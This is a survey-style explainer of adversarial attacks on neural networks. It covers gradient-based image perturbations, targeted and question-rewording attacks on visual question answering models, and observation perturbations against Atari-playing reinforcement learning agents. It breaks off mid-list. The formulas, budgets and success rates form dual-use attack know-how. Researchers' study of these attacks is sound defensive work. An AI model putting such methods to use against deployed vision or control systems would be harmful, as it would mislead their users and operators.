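# Adversarial perturbations against visual question answering and deep reinforcement learning agents

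## What a perturbation is, and how image question answering and learned control work

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, computed to alter the model's output. The input is usually an image, and the change is usually too small for a person to notice. Early research concerned classifiers, which assign an image to one of a fixed set of categories. In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) extended the attack to models that answer questions about images. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) extended it to agents that had learned to play video games from the screen, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. Other researchers found that year that an agent can fail even when the attacker alters only some of the images it receives. Both lines of work now apply to robots that turn a camera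 image and a written instruction into movement.

### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

A neural network classifier takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer. Anyone who has the network's parameters θ can also compute a gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters while the images stay fixed, whereas an attack adjusts the image and leaves the parameters unchanged.

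Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported what this makes possible. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces the label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on l (a number that is large when the network gives l a low probability). They then searched for a weight at which the label only just flipped. The method made AlexNet, an image-recognition network, give the label "ostrich" to a series of photographs it had recognised correctly. The average distortion was about 0.0065, where 1 is the full range of a pixel.

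They also found that a perturbation computed on one model often misleads another, which is now called transfer. On handwritten digits, perturbations made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a network with two layers of 100 units to misclassify 20.3% of the images, while larger random noise caused it no errors. Perturbations made for the smaller network caused the larger one to misclassify only 6.6%.

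Transfer matters because attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but can train a substitute model and use it to compute perturbations that may also fool the target. Black-box attackers vary widely in how much they know. Huang and colleagues consider one who knows the training environment, the learning algorithm and the network's architecture, and lacks only the target's random starting weights.

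Whether a change counts as small depends on the measure, and the literature uses several norms:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels.
- L0 is the number of pixels changed at all.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance measures human perception perfectly. The attacker's budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed under the chosen norm. Its value depends on the pixel scale. An ε of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 255 used in image files.

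### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the weakness comes from the number of pixels combined with the model's roughly linear behaviour. For example, suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixels in an 84 by 84 greyscale image, which has 7,056 pixels. The weights all have magnitude 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker can change each pixel by 0.001.

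If the attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the rest, each pixel raises the score by 0.00001, for a total of 7,056 × 0.00001, or about 0.071. If each pixel is brightened or darkened at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is √7,056 × 0.00001, or 0.00084. The aligned change is 84 times as strong, even though both changes have the same size under all four norms. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows as pixels are added, which is why resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

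An attacker with an L1 budget could instead make the same total change by moving seven pixels across their whole range. This shifts the score by the same 0.07 if the weights are equal, but it can shift the score much more if they are unequal, because the attacker picks the pixels that affect the score most.

Experiments by Szegedy and colleagues are consistent with this. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

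Ordinary images store 256 levels per colour channel, so one level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Rounding to the nearest level would erase the example's change of 0.001, so the attack works only if the attacker can give the model unrounded numbers. A change of one full level survives rounding and moves the score in the example by about 0.28. Carlini and Wagner round their images before counting a success, and note that most earlier work had ignored rounding.

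Neural networks are not weighted sums, and researchers dispute how far the linear account explains them. Goodfellow and colleagues reply that designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Carlini and Wagner found some support for the linear account. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported evidence against the strict form of the hypothesis. Many networks consist of a great number of exactly linear pieces, and the strict form puts an image and its perturbed version on the same piece. In the paper's tests, the two were on different pieces, with significantly more non-linearity in the attack direction than in a random one.

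That result refutes the strict form, but the arithmetic above still holds, because a function can climb steadily through many pieces if their slopes roughly agree. The linear example is best read as an incomplete theory of adversarial examples that explains why many small changes can add up.

### Methods for computing a perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, applies the worked example to a real network. It treats the loss L as linear around the image and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

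x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong output counts as success. For a targeted attack, which aims at one particular wrong output, y becomes that output and the plus sign becomes a minus. The method computes only one gradient. With an ε of 0.25 on handwritten digits, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. That ε is large, but people can still read the digits easily because the images are nearly black and white.

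Huang and colleagues give versions for other norms. Under L2, the perturbation is the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length. Under L1, the attacker ranks pixels by the size of their gradient and changes the highest-ranked ones as much as possible until the budget is used up.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

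xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π pulls the result back inside the budget around the original image whenever a step leaves it. Recomputing the gradient at each step lets the attack follow the curvature that FGSM ignores. The search can begin at a random point within the budget and restart from others. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is evidence from experiment and falls short of a proof, but it made PGD a natural standard test.

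FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage. The method of Carlini and Wagner fixes the damage and looks for the smallest change. In its L2 form it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( M(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Zₜ is the logit of the target class t, and M is the largest logit among all other classes. While another class is ahead, g is positive and the optimiser reduces it. Once the target leads by a margin κ, g stops falling and the optimiser only reduces the size of the change. When κ is zero, the target needs only a minimal lead. A larger κ produces more confident errors, which Carlini and Wagner used to transfer attacks to other models. The constant c balances the two terms, and a binary search finds the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. To keep pixels valid, the method writes the new image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and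 optimises w without constraints.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven formulas for g and found that the best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three. The worst was the standard training loss, which earlier papers had favoured. Their attacks also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, so when an attack fails, the model may be strong or the attack may just be weak.

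### Answering a question about an image

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the free-form version, with a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. A typical question is "What is the mustache made of?" Nearly 90% of the answers for real photographs are one word long.

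This brevity allowed the researchers to treat the task as classification. In their model, a network trained for image recognition converts the picture to a list of numbers, and a second network processes the question word by word and converts it to another list. The model multiplies the two lists element by element and passes the result through further layers to a softmax over the 1,000 most frequent answers, which cover 82.67% of the answers in the data. The model is therefore a function p(a | x, q) that gives the probability of each candidate answer a for an image x and a question q.

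According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024), most of the recent models that treat the task as classification score each candidate answer separately, because several can be right, while other models generate the answer as text.

Attacking a visual question answering model that treats answering as classification is much like attacking an image classifier. Xu and colleagues define a targeted adversarial example as an image x′, within a set distance of x, that makes the model answer q with the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker takes the gradient through the whole model, including the question network, but changes only the pixels and leaves the question as it was.

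But the question also provides strong evidence about the answer. The best model of Agrawal and colleagues scored 57.75% on a development test. A version given only the question scored 50.39%, and a simpler one given only the image scored 28.13%, slightly worse than answering "yes" every time. Much of the model's accuracy thus came from regularities in the wording, which an attacker who can change only the image cannot alter.

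### Learning to act from images

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures immediate success. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the state is the internal memory of an emulated Atari 2600 console. The agent has no access to this memory and observes only the picture on the screen. Its actions are joystick moves, and its reward is the change in the score.

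A policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. One run of the game from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards. In training, researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay, so that the return from time t is

Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The value V(s) of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues estimates a Q-value for each available action (4 to 18, depending on the game) and takes the action with the highest Q-value. Other algorithms train a network that outputs action probabilities directly. Both kinds of network resemble a classifier in that they take pixels as input and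 output a score for each option, and the same gradient methods apply.

A single screen often leaves out information the agent needs. In Pong, for example, it shows the ball's position but not its direction. Mnih and colleagues therefore give the network the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, so that it can infer motion. The input then has 28,224 numbers. In the linear example above, the advantage of an aligned perturbation over a random one rises from 84 for one screen to 168 if the attacker can alter all four.

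Atari agents also skip pictures. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes the common arrangement, in which the agent acts on every fourth picture and repeats its action in between. The agent therefore makes 15 decisions per second, and a stack of four covers 16 pictures of the original game. From here on, a frame is one image that the agent receives at one time step, excluding skipped pictures. Each frame stays in the stack for four consecutive decisions, so an attacker who alters it on arrival affects four inputs.

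The pace of play also limits the attacker. Carlini and Wagner's evaluation used 200,000 optimisation steps for a single image, in 20 rounds of search with 10,000 steps each. An attacker who must respond to a live game within a fifteenth of a second needs a method that takes far less computation, and FGSM is the obvious candidate.

The attacks covered here all alter a model's observations after training has ended. They differ from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the data or experience the model learns from. They also differ from attacks by a hostile opponent, another player who makes legal moves chosen to confuse the agent, because the agent then sees an unusual situation accurately. In an observation attack, the agent acts on an altered frame, while the environment continues from its real state and gives the real reward. The perturbation can therefore lower the return only by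 changing an action, and the size of the drop depends on how much that action mattered at that moment.

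## 2017 to 2021: perturbed images against question answering models

In 2017 researchers could already make an image classifier return almost any label they chose, but they did not know whether more complex vision systems had the same weakness. One group had just found that adversarial images made for classifiers did not fool object detectors, which locate the objects in a picture as well as labelling them. Models that answer questions about images have similar additional components, and Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether these protect the models from adversarial images.

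A question answering model with localisation proposes regions of the image and describes each one. A model with attention uses the image and the question to give every part of the image a weight, and answers mostly from the heavily weighted parts. A modular model assembles a network from smaller parts to suit the question. Each of these designs might make an attack harder, because the perturbation would have to mislead both the part that selects where in the image to focus and the part that identifies what is there.

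There was also reason to expect that attention and modular structure would not protect a model. A white-box attacker can take gradients through attention weights as through any other layer. And because the attacker does not change the question, a modular model that builds its network from the question builds the same network at every step of the attack.

Xu and colleagues tested localisation on DenseCap, a model that proposes 1,000 regions in an image and writes a caption for each. They tried to put one false caption on every region while leaving the regions where they were. The attack failed on only 17 of the 5,000 combinations of five target captions and 1,000 images, under a lenient standard that counted a single rough match among the five top-ranked captions as success. When they required the top caption to match word for word, three of the five targets still succeeded on more than half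 of the images. In one example, DenseCap correctly picked out the plates on a table but captioned them "a window on a building".

### The attack on question answering

For question answering, Xu and colleagues chose two attention-based models with similar accuracy but different structures. MCB (multimodal compact bilinear pooling) won the 2016 VQA challenge and uses the same network for every question. N2NMN is modular and predicts a new network layout for each question.

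The attack looks for an image x′, close to the original x, that minimises

L(t) + λ₁ · 1(p ≠ t) · (τ − L(p)) + λ₂ · max(0, d(x′, x) − B + m)

Here t is the target answer and p is the answer the model currently gives. L(a) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to answer a when it sees x′. The factor 1(p ≠ t) equals 1 while the model gives some other answer and 0 once it gives the target. The terms do the following:

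- L(t) falls as the target answer becomes more probable.
- The term with τ falls as the answer currently in the lead becomes less probable. The constant τ is log K, where K is the number of candidate answers. The leading answer always has a probability of at least 1/K, so this choice keeps the term from going negative.
- The term with λ₂ is zero while the distance d is below B − m, and rises steeply beyond that.

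With λ₁ set to 1, as in the experiments, the two terms that concern answers add up to a constant plus the gap between the leading answer's logit and the target's. This is equivalent to the best of the loss formulas that Carlini and Wagner had compared. But their method always penalizes the size of the perturbation, whereas this attack applies no penalty within the bound, which lets it make the model more confident in the false answer.

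The search starts from the original image plus random noise. At each step it checks the model's answer and adjusts the pixels along the gradient. It runs for at least 50 steps, so if the model gives the target answer early, the remaining steps raise its confidence in that answer. After that, it stops once the model gives the target answer, or at 1,000 steps if the model never does. Xu and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result.

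The distance d is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, and the bound B is 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 8% of the range. Because d is an average, individual pixel values can change by more than B. Random noise at the bound would show as grain on a plain wall, so the bound alone does not guarantee an invisible change. In practice, the attack's average distance was below 10, or under 4% of the range, and Xu and colleagues found the altered images hard to tell from the originals by eye. A 4% change is still about six times the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed against AlexNet, though their method looked for the smallest change that would work.

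Xu and colleagues also proved that the image minimising the loss satisfies the bound, provided λ₂ · m exceeds the original image's L(t) plus λ₁τ. They used λ₂ = 10 and m = 2. With 3,000 candidate answers, typical at the time, the condition holds if the model gives the target a probability of at least 0.000006 on the original image. The proof applies to the true minimum, which a 1,000-step search may not find.

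### Which answers an attacker could force

Xu and colleagues ran the attack on four sets of targets, all drawn from the VQA dataset or built from its questions. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave exactly the target answer.

| Targets | Combinations of image, question and answer | Success on MCB | Success on N2NMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by hand: plausible but wrong | 100 | 100% | 100% |
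| 6,000 question-answer pairs, each on 5 images | 30,000 | 94.67–95.15%, depending on the image | 94.25–96.15%, depending on the image |
| 10 question-answer pairs, each on 5,000 images | 50,000 | Nine pairs on every image, one on none | Nine pairs on every image, one on none |
| Answers of the wrong type for the question | 500 | 7.8% | 4.6% |

Before the attack, both models answered every question in the hand-picked set correctly. Afterwards they gave the false answer every time, nearly always with a probability above 0.7. Attention therefore protected neither model. Modular structure helped a little, since N2NMN was usually less confident in the false answer than MCB, but it gave that answer about as often.

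The Carlini-Wagner method did almost as well, also succeeding on all 100 hand-picked targets and coming within one percentage point of the new attack on the 30,000. The new attack's clear advantage was in confidence, partly because the version of Carlini-Wagner in the comparison did not optimize for a higher target probability once the target was the most probable answer.

Some of the failures among the 30,000 were close to successes. For the question "Where is the boy's shadow?" the target was "to left", and both models answered "left" on all five images, which counted as failure. N2NMN also answered "military" when the target was "navy". But most of the pattern in the failures came from the pairing of question and target, as the test with 5,000 images shows best. Nine pairs worked on every image and the tenth on none, whereas if the images had caused the difficulty, each pair should have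 worked on some and failed on others. The pair that failed also differed between the models. For MCB it was a question about why a girl was standing with an object in each hand, with the target "playing wii", and for N2NMN it was "Who manufactured this plane?" with the target "japan".

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the language prior, the model's tendency to favour certain answers because of the question's wording alone. In the training data, "how many" questions have numbers as answers and "what color" questions have colours. Changing pixels therefore mostly moves the model among answers that fit the type of question. To test this, they took 100 questions of five types, such as "what color" and "how many", and gave each a target answer from a different type. The attack's success rates fell to 7.8% and 4.6%. By contrast, earlier work on image classifiers had reported that an attacker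 could reach any label from any image.

A smaller experiment, with one question and one attacked image, supports the same explanation but does not settle it. Xu and colleagues asked each model "What sport is this?" about 5,000 different images and counted the answers. They then tried to force each of those answers on a single image. Every answer that had come up at least once could be forced with a probability above about 0.1, and more frequent answers tended to be easier to force. N2NMN had produced fewer distinct answers, which may be why it was slightly harder to attack.

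This limit protects the models less than the low percentages suggest. In one failed attack, the question was "What animal is next to the man?" and the target answer was "partly". MCB never gave that answer, but its top answer on the altered image was "yes", with a probability of 4.2%, followed by "middle" and "on wall". The attack still prevented the model from answering the question correctly, so it would have counted as a success if it had been untargeted. An attacker who wants to deceive a person also has little use for nonsensical answers, since people might believe only false answers that fit the question.

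### What happened to the attention maps

Xu and colleagues also compared attention maps before and after the attack. When asked about the sign in one photograph, both models originally focused most of their attention on a stop sign. On the altered photographs, MCB's attention moved to a street sign and it answered that the sign was a one-way sign, probably because street signs and one-way signs are both long metal rectangles. In another example, the attention moved from the railway tracks to windows that resembled those of a bus.

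In DenseCap, by contrast, the regions stayed in place while the captions changed. The attackers optimised the DenseCap perturbations to preserve the regions, whereas the question answering attack could change anything that raised the target's probability, and moving the attention was one way to do that. An attention map is therefore a poor check for tampering with the input, because it can move along with the answer or stay correct while the answer changes. The attention evidence is only a handful of examples, though, and does not establish how often the maps moved.

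Most of this work concerned white-box attackers, but Xu and colleagues also tested transfer on the 100 hand-picked targets. Of the images made for MCB, 79 also fooled N2NMN, and 60 of those made for N2NMN fooled MCB. These rates are high for targeted attacks, which almost never transfer from a single image classifier to another. The likely reason, they say, is that both models took their image features from the same pre-trained network, ResNet-152. The attacker therefore had, in effect, white-box access to much of the second model. The result is better evidence of the risk in sharing components than of an attacker's ability to fool an unrelated system.

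### Using attention to aim the perturbation

If a successful attack tends to move the model's attention, an attacker might do better by concentrating on the regions the model already attends to. In *Attend and Attack*, Sharma, Kalra and colleagues (2018) trained a second neural network to do this. It takes the image features, weighted by the victim's own attention map, and produces a perturbation for the whole 448 by 448 image. It is trained to raise the victim's loss on the correct answer, with a penalty for the size of the change, while the victim's parameters stay fixed. Once trained, the network can perturb a new image in a single pass instead of a search of hundreds of steps.

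The untargeted attack reduced the accuracy of a 2017 attention model by Kazemi and Elqursh from 61.1% to 33.4%. FGSM reduced it to 47.9%, and an iterated version to 40.8%. For comparison, the model of Agrawal and colleagues scored about 50% on a similar test when it received only the question. The models differ, but a score as low as 33% suggests that the perturbed image misled the model and was worse than no image.

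The gain varied by question type. Accuracy dropped from 62.3% to 12.8% on colour questions and from 66.8% to 37.0% on yes/no questions, but barely changed on counting questions, from 31.7% to 30.9%. Plain iterated FGSM was the more effective attack on counting questions and on the mixed remainder. These figures are best treated as a rough ranking, because no single weighting of the four question types reproduces the overall scores for all the attacks.

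The comparison of noise levels is even weaker. Sharma and colleagues report noise of 0.0048 per pixel and channel for their attack, 0.2 for Carlini-Wagner and about 0.68 for the FGSM family. They define noise as a mean squared difference, with pixels running from 0 to 1, so 0.0048 is a root-mean-square change of about 18 levels out of 255, close to the bound of Xu and colleagues, and 0.68 would wipe out most of the picture. Either the scale was different or the competing attacks ran at unreasonable settings. Sharma and colleagues' version of Carlini-Wagner, which left accuracy at 48.9%, also used the standard training loss instead of the formula that Carlini and Wagner had found to work best. Xu and colleagues had succeeded on every hand-picked target with a better version. Attention may well help an attacker target the perturbation, but the test did not compare it with the strongest alternative.

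### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

All these attacks assume that the attacker can edit each pixel of the image separately. Someone who can only rearrange a room or adjust the lights has much less control. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) measured this difference in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, using CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated 3D scenes with questions about the objects in them. They placed a renderer, which turns a scene description into an image, in front of the question answering model so that the attack could follow the gradient back through the image to the scene description.

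The victim was another modular model, which turns the question into a small program and runs it on the image. The attacks were untargeted and covered 100 images on which the model had answered all the questions correctly. To keep the changes hard to see, Zeng and colleagues cut off any pixel change above 18 levels. They report the average visible change as a share of the full brightness range:

| What the attacker changes | Success rate | Average change in the picture |
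|---|---|---|
| Pixels directly | 96.33% | 0.21% |
| Surface normals (the direction each point of a surface faces) | 83.67% | 0.68% |
| Lighting | 48.67% | 0.95% |
| Material | 8.33% | 1.23% |
| Normals, lighting and material together | 90.67% | 0.88% |

Success fell and the changes became more visible as each adjustment affected more of the picture at once. Pixel attacks are strong because the attacker can push each pixel in its most damaging direction, which isn't possible when a change in lighting alters many pixels together. The high figure for surface normals should be read cautiously, because the map of normals has as many points as the picture and the attacker adjusts each one separately. The attack therefore amounts to pixel editing in another form, and no one could reshape a real object that finely.

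In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues tested changes closer to those a person could physically make. They used Blender, a more realistic renderer, and allowed changes to the lights and to the objects' colour, position and rotation. Blender provides no gradients, so they estimated them by slightly raising and lowering a setting and comparing the model's outputs. Within 500 steps they succeeded on 22 of 100 targets, compared with 66 when they changed pixels directly under the same limit. Many of the 22 successes relied mainly on changing the colour of the object in question. They inspected these and judged that the original answers were still correct, but did not physically build any of the scenes.

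In one of their examples, an untargeted attack led the model to answer "no" to a question about an object's shape. The language prior is therefore a tendency a model learns from its training data, and a perturbation can sometimes overcome it.

### Changing the question

An attacker might also leave the image alone and change the wording of the question. Text has no equivalent of a tiny pixel change, because replacing one word is visible and may change the question's meaning. Researchers therefore looked for both over-sensitivity, where a model's answer changes although the meaning has not, and over-stability, where the answer stays the same although the meaning has changed.

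Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, found both in the model that Sharma and colleagues attacked. They measured how much each word contributed to an answer with integrated gradients, a method that moves gradually from an empty question to the real one and adds up the gradient along the way. The words' contributions sum to the total change in the answer's probability. The words that contributed most were often generic ones such as "what", "how" and "there", while nouns often contributed very little. The model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. Among the questions it had answered correctly, replacing the subject with an unrelated noun left 75.6% of the answers unchanged.

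Mudrakarta and colleagues then used the influential words to build prefixes that add nothing to a question's meaning. "In not many words" reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%, and "what is the answer to" reduced it to 31.7%. Accuracy drops to 19% if the attacker can try three such prefixes on each question and keep whichever works. Three control prefixes built from words with little influence, such as "tell me", together reduced it only to 46.9%. Some of the drop therefore comes from adding any unfamiliar opening, but much more comes from the choice of words.

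They also found that the model kept 44.3% of its accuracy when the question was empty, and concluded that it relied largely on the image. That inference is doubtful, because guessing common answers could explain most of the result. The remaining accuracy is about 27%, close to what Agrawal and colleagues reported for their image-only model, which did no better than always answering "yes".

Ordinary rewording also causes errors. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) generated paraphrases by translating questions into Portuguese or French and back. They turned the paraphrases that changed an answer into general replacement rules. This black-box attack needed only the model's outputs. Changing "color" to "colour" made 2.2% of the correct answers wrong, and changing "what" to "which" before a noun made 3.9% wrong. Four rules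 together changed more than 10%. The training data contained no "which" questions and probably few British spellings, so these errors seem more likely to come from gaps in the data than from many tiny changes adding up, as they do across pixels.

Huang, Alfadly and colleagues (2019) varied the method in *Assessing the Robustness of Visual Question Answering* by attaching related questions to the original one and treating the less similar ones as stronger noise. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, tested prefixes on models trained to answer blind people's questions about their own photographs. A combination of two phrases reduced one model's accuracy from 53% to 38.16%, close to the 35.43% it scored with no question. This failure was milder than those in the earlier work because the model called 97% of the questions unanswerable, up from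 58%, and a refusal is better for a blind user than a confident mistake.

Training could repair some of this. *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019) describes a model that rewords each question based on its own answer, then learns to answer both wordings alike. In *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering* (2020), Tang, Ma and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases and perturbed images together. Before this training, paraphrases changed 36.72% of the model's answers but lowered its accuracy by only 10 points, partly because some of the changes turned wrong answers into right ones. The training raised accuracy by 1.84 points on ordinary examples and 21.55 points on adversarial ones. However, Tang and colleagues perturbed the image features extracted by an object detector rather than the pixels. An attacker who controls only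 the picture cannot set those features directly, so the gain may not carry over to pixel attacks.

### Hard questions without any perturbation

The AdVQA dataset is also called adversarial, but it involves no perturbation. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) asked people to look at an unaltered photograph and write a valid question that a strong model would get wrong. Other people then checked that the model had failed. Finding such a question took about five attempts and four minutes, and the dataset has 28,522 of them. Typical questions are about the brand of a television or the number of cartoons on a cat's tie.

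Most of the models that Sheng and colleagues tested scored between 25% and 34% on AdVQA, where people scored 91%. Many of these models scored around 70% on the standard test. Unlike the errors above, these occur with unaltered images and clear questions, because the model lacks a skill that the answer requires, often the ability to read text in the image. Resistance to perturbations may not help with these errors. VILLA, a model trained on adversarial perturbations, scored about 26%, no better than comparable models without that training.

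AdVQA also shows how quickly the models attacked in earlier work became outdated. By 2021 the leading systems were transformers, a newer type of network, trained on large collections of captioned images before they were trained on questions. MCB and N2NMN are now mainly of historical interest, and the success rates of attacks on them cannot be applied to current models, which later researchers have attacked by other means. *VQAttack* (2024), for instance, alters the image and the question together.

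## 2017: perturbing every frame an agent sees, then only some

An attack on an image classifier succeeds or fails on a single image, but an agent playing a game makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and many of its mistakes don't reduce its return. Researchers therefore had to find out whether a perturbation could change an agent's actions, how much the changed actions would reduce its return, and how many frames an attacker had to alter to ruin its performance.

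Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame. Two other groups tried to do the same damage while perturbing fewer frames: Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, and Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

### Applying the fast gradient sign method to a policy

FGSM raises a classifier's loss on the correct label, but nobody labels the frames of a game with correct actions. Huang and colleagues used the agent's own preference instead. They assumed that a well-trained agent usually chooses well, and took as the label the action it rates highest on the unaltered input, written a* here. The loss is

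J(x) = −log π(a* | x)

where π(a | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a when it receives input x. FGSM changes the pixels to raise J, which makes a* less probable. The attack is untargeted, so the action that replaces a* may be disastrous or nearly as good.

This works directly on policies that output probabilities, but a DQN outputs Q-values and always takes the action with the highest one. Expressed as a probability distribution, that choice gives the chosen action a probability of 1 and the others 0, and a very small change to the image almost never alters it. The gradient is therefore zero for nearly every input and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. Huang and colleagues solved this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that change smoothly with the pixels. The attacker uses the softmax only to compute the gradient,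 and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value during play.

### Four games and three training algorithms

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Some agents were DQNs, and the others were trained with TRPO (trust region policy optimization) or A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which both train a network to output action probabilities. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy. A3C runs many copies of the agent in parallel and also trains a critic, an output that estimates the value of each state.

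For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept up to three whose scores came close to the best. They averaged the return over ten episodes.

Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable. In many cases, an L∞ perturbation with an ε of 0.001 cut the average return by half or more. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, particularly to L∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This ranking is based on few networks, though, because for some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one of the five agents played well enough to include.

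Huang and colleagues also compared norms, setting the L1 and L2 budgets to the norms of a perturbation that changes every input value by ε. With four stacked screens of 84 by 84 pixels, an ε of 0.001 gives an L1 budget of about 28, enough to move 28 of the 28,224 values across their whole range. At the same ε, the L1 attacks reduced the return the most. In one Pong example, the attack added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball, losing the point. A person could see such a change, so the L1 attack suits an attacker who doesn't need to hide it.

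They also tested two kinds of black-box attacker. The first lacked only the target's starting weights, and computed the perturbations on an agent trained in the same way. The second didn't know the training algorithm either, and used an agent trained with a different one. The perturbations did less damage when the attacker knew less, but even the second attacker significantly reduced the return in most games, especially at larger values of ε.

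L1 perturbations transferred best. For most combinations of game and algorithm, those computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm did almost as much damage as those computed on the target itself. L1 perturbations like the false ball may transfer better because any network that has learned to play Pong must respond to something that looks like a ball, whereas a faint pattern spread over the whole screen may depend more on one network's particular weights.

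Behzadan and Munir also tested attacks on DQN agents in 2017. According to *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey of security problems in reinforcement learning, more than 70% of their perturbations transferred between two models. This figure counts individual perturbations, so it doesn't measure how much of its score an agent would lose. In both studies, the attacker could train a substitute on the same task as the target, which requires access to the environment or a good copy of it.

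### What a change of 0.001 assumes about access

Huang and colleagues acknowledged that a change of 0.001 disappears when the frames are converted to ordinary 8-bit images. An attacker therefore has to add a perturbation this small after the agent's software has rescaled the 8-bit pixels to numbers between 0 and 1, but before the network reads them.

Frame stacking also complicates the attack. FGSM computes a change for all four screens in the input, but the agent has already stored three of them when the newest arrives. Tekgul and Marchal (2021) point out in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory. They consider this unrealistic because anyone who can do so can ruin the agent's play without computing a perturbation.

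The results at 0.001 are therefore better evidence of how sensitive the networks are than of what an outsider could do to them. But the attack also works with perturbations large enough to survive rounding. Tekgul and Marchal repeated the FGSM attack on Pong, Breakout and Freeway with ε up to 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels. At ε = 0.01, the return of DQN agents fell from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum, in Pong, and from 34 to 0 in Freeway. Across the nine combinations of game and training algorithm they tested, only one agent, playing Freeway, kept part of its performance. Random noise caused no significant drop.

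FGSM was also fast enough, taking one or two milliseconds per input when the attacker had about 16 milliseconds before the next frame. The attacker still had to rewrite stored frames, which Tekgul and Marchal avoided by computing perturbations in advance that work on any frame.

### Perturbing one frame in ten

Kos and Song tested only A3C on Pong, with smaller frames of 42 by 42 grey pixels. They first compared FGSM with random noise, drawn uniformly for each pixel between 0 and a maximum. A maximum of 0.02 barely affected the agent, while 0.05 severely reduced its return. FGSM damaged the agent's performance with an ε of 0.001.

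Noise with a maximum of 0.05 has a root-mean-square size of about 0.029, or 29 times that of the FGSM perturbation. The linear example given earlier predicts a ratio of 42 for a frame of this size. The two ratios are of the same order, but the match can only be rough, because the noise never darkens a pixel and so brightens the whole picture, and because Kos and Song tested only a few noise levels.

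They then compared four schedules, all with an ε of 0.001:

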